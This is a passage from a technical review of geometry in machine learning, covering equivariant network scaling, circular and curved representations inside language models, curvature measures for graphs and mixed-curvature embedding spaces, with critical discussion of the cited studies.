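*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still treats the choice between built-in physics and scale as open. Part of the dispute is whether to measure compute in arithmetic operations or in training time. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer cut arithmetic operations by a factor of about 13. But two of their models with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, and the plain transformers used the hardware better, so most of the advantage could disappear when measured in hours. In the essay *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi says equivariant networks are orders of magnitude slower on current hardware.

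That penalty depends on the implementation. Gerhartz and colleagues' networks train four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used equivariant design, and the tetrahedral transformer processes data 2.6 times as fast as a small eSEN while making smaller errors. In Kreiman and colleagues' comparison, however, the equivariant network has over 150 times fewer parameters than the non-equivariant one.

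Differences in how compute was counted can't explain the disagreement about exponents, because Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh both counted operations, and only Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a better exponent for equivariant models. Their tasks and networks also differ. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared families that also differ in the geometric information they use. Kreiman and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the disagreement, because equal accuracy at one budget doesn't show which model improves faster as the budget grows. Training a plain transformer and eSEN on the same molecules over a wide range of budgets would test this directly.

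## Do networks with flat spaces form curved representations on their own?

Designers choose the geometry of a hyperbolic or equivariant network. Most language models start with flat vectors, often with thousands of coordinates, but training can still place the vectors for one kind of data on a circle or a curved sheet inside that space. The ambient geometry is that of the whole flat space, where distance is measured in a straight line, and the intrinsic geometry is that of the circle or sheet, where distance is measured along it. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in the ambient space and about 3.14 apart along the circle.

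John Nash proved in 1956 that every smoothly curved space, including hyperbolic space, fits into a flat space of enough dimensions with all lengths along the surface preserved exactly. The distortion theorems for trees still hold, because they concern straight-line distances. Those are also the distances a network layer can compute most directly, since it works with inner products. For nearby points, the straight-line distance is close to the distance along the surface. Two points a seventh of a turn apart on a circle, for example, are only 3% closer in a straight line than along the arc. The practical question is therefore whether later layers use a curved arrangement at all and, if so, which distances they compute from it.

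"Curved" also has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier sections. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube still has zero intrinsic curvature, and so does any one-dimensional curve, however much it bends. The best-documented shapes in language models are one-dimensional curves, so they are evidence of bending and sometimes of a closed loop, but not of spherical or hyperbolic geometry.

### Days of the week on a circle

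In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for curved representations without deciding in advance where to look. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and tested whether the pattern in each group could be split into independent one-dimensional parts. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this test. All three formed circles in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a newer model.

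A circle suits calendar arithmetic. To find the day two days after Monday, a network can rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn and take the inner product of the result with each day's point. The inner product is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give. The researchers then edited the internal state at the word for the day or month, moving its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replacing the rest of the state with an average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as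 much as copying the whole state from a prompt about the other day or month.

They had fitted this circle using the correct labels, so it might have been one that the model doesn't use. But the plane that the autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well. After the intervention in layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When they reused both circles two layers earlier, the autoencoder's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had no effect.

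It is less certain how the models do the arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites recent work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using that circle to compute. According to that work's title, Llama uses base-10 addition instead.

### Seven points or a ring

Seven points arranged in a circle, one for each day of the week, don't establish that the representation is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it is, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested for a continuous ring in Llama-3.1-8B by fitting a smooth closed curve through the average states for the seven days and moving the model's state along it in equal steps.

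When they moved the state in layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output followed the curve more smoothly when they intervened in layer 28, near the end of the model. They also measured how strongly a small change in layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days, and the minima extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

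The shifts by time of day were small. In prompts that gave a clock time, they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

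Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce states in the gap between them either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state moved towards the centre as the odds became more even, by 21% to 27% at the even split. It then moved back out along the other day's spoke. In ordinary web text, the context shifted the states for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the states formed seven separate clusters.

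Weekdays are a hard case for a continuous ring because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also acknowledge that the scores of the weekday words cause part of the sevenfold pattern. Whether the ring has points between the days makes little difference to the distances between days. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle in two flat dimensions reproduce the number of days between any two weekdays with a worst-case distortion of 1.34.

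### Counting characters along a curve

A quantity with more values gives a clearer example of a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives word pieces, not characters, so it must compute how long the current line is and whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model broke lines in the right places with high probability.

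They averaged the model's internal states after its second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same setup to openly available models and also found features that each peak within a particular range of positions.

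A straight line is almost enough for reading the count. A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, explained 98.5% of its variance. With these line widths, the typical error is four or five characters. A classifier with 150 separate outputs had an error of 5.

The bends help the model compare two counts, the number of characters so far in a line of text and the line's maximum width. An attention head scores a pair of positions by the inner product of their vectors, after multiplying each by a learned matrix. If the counts lay on a straight line, then for any fixed width this score could only rise or fall steadily as the text grew longer, so it could not peak when the text is, say, five characters short of the limit. On a bent curve it can, because a rotation can align the point for 45 characters with the point for a width of 50. Gurnee and colleagues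 found heads that do this, each with its own offset, and together they give a precise estimate of the room left in the line of text.

Giving each count its own dimension would also work, but it would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that uses fewer dimensions but still keeps different counts distinguishable. Because of this compression, the similarity between two counts drops below zero as they move apart and then rises again. The same ripples appear in a toy model that compresses 150 points on a circle into five dimensions.

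Two interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Removing it raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a 42-character line, replacing the part of the state in these six dimensions with the average for another character count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Trees in flat activations

Researchers found trees in flat activations before they found circles. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning looked for grammar in the language models ELMo and BERT. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt and Manning learned one matrix B for all sentences, so that for the vectors x and y of two words

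‖B(x − y)‖²

came close to the path length between the two words in the tree. On new sentences, the squared distances recovered most of the links. The square is what one would expect from the exact embedding of trees described earlier, which needs only 19 dimensions for a sentence of 20 words. But a probe of this kind shows only that the tree is recoverable, and it involves no intervention to test whether the model uses it.

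In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) study hierarchies of concepts. They require that moving a model's state in the *animal* direction make words for animals more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They prove that, if such vectors exist, the step from *animal* to *mammal* is perpendicular to the step from *mammal* to *dog*. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances then add up down the hierarchy, as in the exact tree embedding. Their result doesn't fix the angle between the steps from *mammal* to *dog* and from *mammal* to *cat*, so it doesn't guarantee that all squared distances equal path lengths.

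Whether two word vectors are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates. The last layer scores each word by the inner product of the model's state with a vector for that word. Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix and making a compensating change to the states can change the angles between the word vectors without changing any predictions. Park and colleagues choose the matrix that gives the word vectors equal spread in every direction, which is called whitening.

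They tested the theory on Google's model Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. For each category, they estimated a vector from some of its words and projected the vectors of other words onto it. Held-out words from the category landed near 1, as the theory predicts, and random words landed near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words no longer landed near 1.

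*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, reports that the right angles also appear for nonsense categories made of random objects, and for word vectors from an untrained model. A small example shows why. Suppose three words have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1, as whitening tends to produce. Represent a parent category by their average, (a + b + c)/3, and a child category that contains only the first word by a. The step from parent to child is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the parent is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The right angle arises because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, whatever the words mean.

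In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and that set inclusion alone produces right angles. When Park estimated the parent's and the child's vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled categories but remained for real ones. Right angles alone are therefore weak evidence of a learned hierarchy. Right angles that remain after this split are better evidence, because they require words in a real category to share a direction.

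The method also covers only single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't place *Babe Ruth* under *baseball player*. That paper instead learns a linear map from a concept's vector in one layer to its parent's vector in a later one.

### Measuring how far activations are from flat

The studies so far each looked at one kind of concept. In *Curveball Steering* (March 2026), Raval, Song and colleagues tried to measure the curvature of activations in general. For each of four concepts, such as power-seeking, they trained several variational autoencoders on a language model's activations. An autoencoder's decoder turns a short code into an activation, so a path between two codes traces a path through activation space. The length of the shortest such path is the geodesic distance. For 500 random pairs of codes per concept,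 they divided the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the two codes. They say a flat space would give ratios close to 1. They found many ratios well above 1, and the distribution of ratios differed between concepts.

This ratio depends heavily on the learned metric, because it divides a length in activation space by a length in code space. If a decoder multiplies every code by 3 and lays the result out on a flat plane, every geodesic is three times as long as the distance between the codes, so the ratio is 3 although nothing is curved. A flat decoder that stretches only one direction by 3 gives ratios anywhere between 1 and 3. So neither a high average nor a wide spread is enough to show curvature. The method also lengthens paths, by design, through regions where the decoders disagree, which tend to be regions with few data. Dividing the geodesic length by the straight-line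 distance between the two decoded activations would remove the problem of scale. That ratio would be 1.57 for opposite points on a circle.

On artificial data placed on spheres, the ratio rose with the known curvature. This shows that curvature can raise the ratio, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

Raval and colleagues also compared two ways of steering, or changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations as it writes. Straight steering adds the same vector to every activation. Curved steering computes 20 new coordinates from products of an activation's entries, takes a straight step in those coordinates and maps the result back, which bends the path in the original space. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour, and the last four give the increase in a judge model's score from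 0 to 100. "Corrigible" answers accept correction by humans.

| Behaviour or tone | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
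| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviour. On tone, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. On Phi-3.5-mini, straight steering moved none of the four behaviours by more than 3 points, so part of the curved method's lead on that model comes from a weak baseline.

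Better results from curved steering are also not direct evidence of a curved surface. Raval and colleagues found that different clusters of activations need different steering directions. Curved steering can change direction between clusters, which a single vector can't do, but it would have the same advantage if the clusters were flat and in different places. In their test on artificial spheres, the curved method mapped points back by averaging training examples, which keeps them close to the data. Straight steps had no such limit and were up to 20 units long, while the smallest sphere had a radius of 0.5 before a random map into 512 dimensions.

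### What a learned shape costs

Networks with flat spaces can evidently form circles and bent curves on their own. These shapes may come directly from the training text. Gupta and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace circular arrangements to statistical regularities in the data, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), judging by its title, gives a similar origin for hierarchies. Choosing a flat space therefore doesn't rule these shapes out.

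None of the experiments on circles, counts or hierarchies measured how much text a model needed before the shape appeared, or compared it with a model that had the shape built in, so they don't show whether building it in would reduce the number of training examples needed. The comparisons of flat and hyperbolic language models don't show this either, because the models scored too close to chance. A model that has the shape may also be unable to use it, as GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic shows.

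A curved representation in a flat space takes up extra dimensions. The days of the week take two flat dimensions and the character count takes six, which is little for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 coordinates per state. An embedding with ten coordinates for a whole taxonomy doesn't have room for this. On WordNet, tuned flat embeddings stayed far behind hyperbolic ones at such small sizes.

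## How can one tell which geometry a dataset has?

A model with ten coordinates per item depends heavily on the space its designer picks, while a flat model with thousands of coordinates can learn curved representations. Designers often choose the space by computing a number from the data before training, but different measures can indicate different geometries for the same graph.

### Four points at a time

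The most common measure is Gromov hyperbolicity, written δ. Take four points w, x, y and z and pair them off in the three possible ways:

d(w, x) + d(y, z),  d(w, y) + d(x, z),  d(w, z) + d(x, y).

For these four points, δ is half the difference between the two largest sums. The δ of the whole dataset is the largest δ for any four of its points.

In the small taxonomy, each way of splitting *mammal*, *dog*, *cat* and *horse* into two pairs puts *mammal* with one animal at distance 1 and leaves the other two animals at distance 2. All three sums are therefore 3, so δ is 0. A star with more leaves also has δ = 0. In a ring of four nodes, pairing opposite nodes gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the other two pairings give 1 + 1 = 2, so δ is 1.

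The link between δ and curvature appears at large distances. Four points a quarter turn apart on a flat circle of radius r have δ = 0.59r, so δ grows in proportion to the radius. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, δ for the same arrangement never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the circle.

δ is 0 for every tree, so it is the same for a binary tree with a million leaves, which has a distortion of at least 51 when embedded in the plane, and a chain of a million nodes, which fits on a straight line with no error. A small δ may also just mean that distances are short. δ is never more than half the longest distance, so it is at most 1 for any graph whose nodes all lie within two links of each other.

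Because δ is a maximum, one unusual region can determine it. A ring of 40 nodes has δ = 10, and a graph that joins this ring by a single link to a tree of a million nodes also has δ = 10. That is higher than the δ of Citeseer, the least tree-like graph in the comparison by Naddeo and colleagues. Sampling can also make the measured δ too low. Cora's 2,708 nodes form about 2.2 trillion sets of four, and a program that checks only some of them may miss the one with the largest value. Naddeo and colleagues therefore computed δ exactly.

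δ does not depend on node features or the task either. It is 0 both for Disease, where the features alone are enough to predict the links, and for the tree on which shuffling the targets removed the hyperbolic advantage.

### Curvature link by link

Ollivier–Ricci curvature gives each link a value. Suppose one kilogram of sand is divided equally among the neighbours of one end of the link, and another kilogram among the neighbours of the other end. Let W be the smallest average distance, in links, that the first kilogram must move to match the arrangement of the second. The curvature of the link is 1 − W.

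The link between *mammal* and *dog* has negative curvature in the taxonomy that includes *poodle*. *Mammal* has three neighbours, so *dog*, *cat* and *horse* each start with a third of a kilogram. *Dog* has two, so *mammal* and *poodle* must each end up with half a kilogram. The plan that takes the least work moves a third from *dog* to *poodle* and half from *cat* and *horse* to *mammal*, each over one link. The remaining sixth travels three links from *cat* and *horse* to *poodle*. The work is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the curvature is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

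In a triangle, the two ends of a link share a neighbour, so half the sand stays in place. The work is 1/2 and the curvature is +1/2. Every link in a ring of four has curvature 0. Tight clusters therefore tend to have positive curvature, and branching regions negative curvature.

Ricci curvature gives a value for every link, so it can show how curvature varies within a network. *Ricci Curvature of the Internet Topology* (2015) found that it varies widely across the Internet's connections, even though the Internet is negatively curved in Gromov's sense. The paper suggests that a space of constant curvature may be too simple for such a network.

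### The midpoint residual

A third measure compares triangles with flat ones. Let b and c be two neighbours of a node m, and let a be any other node. If m were exactly halfway between b and c in flat space, the distance from a to m would follow from the sides of the triangle:

d(a, m)² = (d(a, b)² + d(a, c)²)/2 − d(b, c)²/4.

The midpoint residual is the true squared distance from a to m minus the flat-space value, divided by 2d(a, m). It is zero in flat space and positive on a sphere. In hyperbolic space it is negative, because triangles are thin and a is closer to m than it would be in flat space.

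On a globe of radius 1, let a be the pole and let b and c lie on the equator, a quarter turn apart. The pole is 1.57 from b, from c and from the point halfway between them. In a flat triangle with the same sides, a would be 1.36 from that halfway point. The residual is +0.20. In the taxonomy, *mammal* is halfway between *dog* and *cat* and is 1 from *horse*. In a flat triangle with the same sides, *horse* would be 1.73 from the halfway point, and the residual is −1.

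In any tree, the residual is −1 if the path from a to m avoids both b and c, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore always 0 in a chain and often negative in a branching tree, while δ doesn't distinguish between the two. The residual can differ from Ollivier–Ricci curvature. In a ring of four nodes, it averages +1/3 over the possible choices of a, whereas every link has an Ollivier–Ricci curvature of 0.

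### Sorting graphs by curvature

CurvBench, a benchmark from June 2026, uses the midpoint residual to sort graphs. In *The Post-GCN Decade Revisited*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the residual over all choices of a, b and c for each node and divide by the longest distance in the graph. They describe the graph by the mean and skewness of these node values. Positive skewness means the extreme values lie mostly above the mean.

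They prove that an embedding with the wrong residuals must distort distances. Suppose an embedding reproduces every distance in the graph to within an error e, which is less than half a link. Then no residual changes by more than C·e, where

C = 1/2 + (5/8)(2D + 1)² + (5/4)(2D + 1)

and D is the longest distance in the graph. A mismatch in the residuals therefore forces a distance error of at least the mismatch divided by C. This is a weak guarantee, because C grows with the square of D. At D = 10 it is about 302, so a mismatch of 1 forces an error of only 0.003 links.

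According to Wang and colleagues, the theorem explains why flat models suit graphs with residuals near zero. But a flat embedding has a residual of zero only if m lands halfway between b and c. In the flat embedding of the taxonomy, *mammal* is not halfway between *dog* and *cat*, and the residual for *horse* is −0.63. The tree's value is −1, so a flat embedding can reproduce much of its negative curvature. Experiments would have to show whether the bands predict which model will perform best.

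The benchmark's nine natural graphs fall into three bands. A graph counts as near zero if its mean is within 0.01 of zero and its skewness is within 0.5 of zero. The table shows the best model on each graph, with accuracy for node classification and ROC AUC for link prediction. GraphMoRE assigns each node to one of several spaces of different curvature, QGCN uses one space that generalises the hyperbolic and spherical ones, and PCNet is a flat network that filters signals on the graph.

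| Band | Graph | Best at classifying nodes | Best at predicting links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Cora | GraphSAGE (flat), 88.3 | GraphMoRE, 96.5 |
| Near zero | Citeseer | PCNet (flat), 75.6 | GraphMoRE, 98.4 |
| Near zero | PubMed | PCNet (flat), 90.0 | GraphMoRE, 98.6 |
| Positive | Airport | GraphMoRE, 90.4 | GraphMoRE, 96.3 |
| Positive | Cornell | GraphSAGE (flat), 73.5 | GAT (flat), 70.1 |
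| Positive | Actor | MLP (flat, no graph), 37.5 | GraphMoRE, 85.5 |
| Negative | Disease | GraphMoRE, 96.1 | GraphMoRE, 74.2 |
| Negative | Telecom | QGCN, 98.3 | HGNN (hyperbolic), 76.2 |
| Negative | CS PhDs | QGCN, 45.4 | PCNet (flat), 84.3 |

On node classification, flat models scored highest on all three graphs with near-zero curvature and on two of the three with positive curvature, while models with mixed curvature scored highest on all three with negative curvature. Two flat models, GraphSAGE and GAT, came second and third on Disease, with GraphSAGE half a point behind the winner, although Wang and colleagues write that no flat model reached the top three in the negative band. Purely hyperbolic networks did not score highest on any of the nine node-classification tasks. On Disease, which is almost exactly a tree, all four of them scored below the MLP.

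The bands are a poor guide to link prediction results. GraphMoRE won on six of the nine graphs, including all the near-zero ones, and the flat PCNet led by 22 points on CS PhDs, a negatively curved graph. The scores on Disease also differ greatly from those in earlier comparisons. The MLP scored 50.7 here, which is chance, but it reached 98 when tuned by Katsman and Gilbert and by Naddeo and colleagues, so the data version or the tuning must differ.

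Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the top models rank similarly on node classification across graphs in the same curvature band (average correlation 0.54), while their rankings are unrelated between bands (0.04). Of the 280 ways to divide the nine graphs into three groups of three, none gave a larger gap. But the bands differ in more than curvature. The near-zero graphs are all citation networks, and 74% to 81% of their links join papers of the same class. In the positive band the share is 13% to 43%, which alone could explain why a model that ignores the graph does well there.

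The sorting is also fragile. Airport, Disease and CS PhDs all have means closer to zero than Cora's, and only their skewness keeps them out of the near-zero band. Airport counts as positively curved, although Naddeo and colleagues found a low δ of 2 for a dataset of that name and hyperbolic models did well on it. Telecom's published mean of −1.14 is impossible under the stated formula. No residual can fall below −1.375, and the formula divides by a longest distance of at least 2, so the mean cannot fall below −0.69.

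Wang and colleagues built four other graphs from medical databases. These graphs have almost the same mean curvature and strongly positive skewness. HAT, a hyperbolic network with attention, was the best of twelve models on two of them and the worst on the other two.

### Spaces with more than one curvature

Many datasets contain both branches and cycles, and no single curvature suits both. *Learning Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Spaces* (Gu, Sala and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several spaces, called factors, into one product space. Each point has a separate position in each factor. *Manify* (2025), a Python library for such spaces, gives the distance between two points as the square root of the sum of their squared distances in the factors. For example, an event could have its category in a hyperbolic factor and its time of day on a circle. Two events 3 apart in category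 and 4 apart in time would then be 5 apart overall.

The signature of a product space lists its factors with their types, dimensions and curvatures. Li, Mukuta and colleagues (2026), in *SL(n) Representation Learning*, count 11.6 billion possible signatures with 64 dimensions in total, even with the strength of the curvatures fixed, which is too many to try. Gu and colleagues instead estimate curvature from the graph. *Spectro-Riemannian Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of the links, adding spherical factors for graphs with many positively curved links and hyperbolic factors for graphs with many negatively curved ones. The paper presents the result as an estimate, not as the best signature. This method gave PubMed both types of factor, but the resulting network, CUSP, scored 66.4% on PubMed in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the lowest of twelve models.

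Training can also set part of the signature. *GeoDM* learns the curvatures of one hyperbolic and one spherical factor, and how much weight each of these and a flat factor has in the distance. It keeps the dimensions fixed because changing them tends to destabilise training. A learned curvature can reveal the data's geometry in clear-cut cases. In Naddeo and colleagues' distance-prediction experiment, the curvature that HGCN learned ended near zero on the flat grid and well away from zero on the tree. But learned curvature is not always a reliable sign. In the image-text models, it fell to its lower limit partly because this was an easy way to reduce the loss.

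A product space is curved only within each factor, so a small triangle that spans one spherical and one hyperbolic direction is flat. *On the Expressive Power of Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Manifolds* proves that, as a result, no choice of signature lets a product space match a typical curved space exactly, even in a small region. This could matter for a network in which the same nodes belong to both a cycle and a hierarchy.

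Li and colleagues' September 2026 paper proposes a single space that avoids the split. Each item is an n × n matrix with determinant 1, which leaves n² − 1 free dimensions. At every point, some direction lies in three planes, one with positive curvature, one flat and one with negative curvature. The user chooses only n and a number p that sets how the space measures length, and doesn't need to choose a signature. The true distance has no simple formula, so Li and colleagues train with a substitute. For items A and B, it is (Σσᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where σ₁, …, σₙ are the singular values of the matrix logarithm of A⁻¹B. The substitute can violate the triangle inequality, so it isn't strictly a distance.

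The table shows how well different spaces reproduce path lengths in KEGG, a biological network, measured by average distortion on test pairs (lower is better).

| Space | 15 dimensions | 63 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.095 | not listed |
| Hyperbolic | 0.091 | not listed |
| Product of three types, adjustable curvatures | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| SL(n) | 0.059 | 0.033 |

At 15 dimensions, SL(4) is barely better than the product space. It does better where links of different curvature meet (0.067 against 0.089, lower is better) and worse in uniform regions (0.056 against 0.033), which fits the idea that coupling curvatures helps. At 63 dimensions the gap is large, but the table has no purely flat space of that size, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to curvature. Squared flat distance would be a useful comparison, because it also violates the triangle inequality and can represent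 any tree exactly.

On a second biological network, HumanCyc, the average distortion was 0.031, compared with 0.053 for the best alternative. On OGBL-PPA, a large network of protein associations, SL(8) ranked 12.8% of withheld links among the top 20 candidates, compared with 9.0% for the best product space.

Extra capacity can lead to overfitting here too. With p = 16 on KEGG, raising n from 12 to 16 cut the training loss about 109-fold but increased the distortion on test pairs by a third.

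### Buying accuracy with dimensions or with curvature

For trees, a designer can compare the two prices directly. The design rule by Rauniyar also takes the spread of a tree's link lengths into account, and instead of a number of flat dimensions it can return a curvature and radius that reach the target distortion in the hyperbolic plane. Solving Rauniyar's flat bound for the dimension, with height h, b children per node and constant factors ignored, gives

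d = (h/2) · ln b / ln(target distortion).

For a binary tree of depth 20, this is 10 dimensions for a distortion of 2 and 73 for 1.1.

The minimum of 73 is necessary but not sufficient, because no flat embedding of a binary tree gets below 1.155. The hyperbolic plane reaches 1.1, but only at high precision, so a designer who uses the rule should check the radius it returns against the limits of the number format. Rauniyar proved the bounds for balanced trees, and the experiments also cover moderately unbalanced ones.

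Stronger curvature may also require more data. Alvarado (2023), in *Curvature-Dimension Tradeoff for Generalization in Hyperbolic Space*, derives a bound on generalisation error for hyperbolic space of curvature −κ in d dimensions. The bound depends on κ and d only through the product √κ·d, so quadrupling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the dimension. Using a tenth of the dimensions but a hundred times the curvature leaves the bound unchanged.

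### A procedure

There is no formula yet for choosing a space based on a measurement of an arbitrary dataset, and Naddeo and colleagues list this as an open problem. The steps below start with the easiest and most informative tests.

1. Fit a flat model without the graph, and tune it properly. Leave the length of its vectors free, since a hidden cap on length is what made flat baselines look weak on WordNet and Disease. If this model already solves the task, the features contain the answer and the shape of the graph hardly matters.

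2. Raise the flat model's dimension until its score stops improving. On WordNet, the tuned flat embedding caught up only between 20 and 50 dimensions. If the score levels off at a good value, a curved space is worth trying only where storage is tight. If it levels off at a poor one, more room isn't the remedy, and the next thing to try is a flat network that uses the graph.

3. Measure curvature on the distances that the task uses. The graph's curvature is relevant to predicting links by distance, but usually not to sorting nodes into unrelated classes. If the target is a number for each node, check whether nodes farther apart in the graph also differ more in that number. Look at the values for all nodes, because an average near zero can hide a mixture, and repeat the training with shuffled targets. A curved model that still wins then owes its lead to something other than the data's geometry.

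Which geometry performs better can also depend on the measure of success. In *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026), flat embeddings picked the correct class 4 to 6 points more often than hyperbolic ones, but hyperbolic embeddings were better at placing a class near its siblings in the tree, with a lead that grew to 5 points at 64 dimensions. Both results held when the models trained on different reference trees.

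4. Compare the geometries at equal numbers of parameters, equal precision and equal tuning effort. Two hyperbolic coordinates of 500 bits take as much storage as 31 flat ones of 32 bits. Matching by name or matrix size can mislead too. Li and colleagues compared SL(8), which has 63 free dimensions, with a space of symmetric 8 × 8 matrices that has only 36. If the curved model wins, compute the effective curvature at its trained points. If they all lie in the nearly flat region around the origin, look for the cause in the loss, the layers or the training data.
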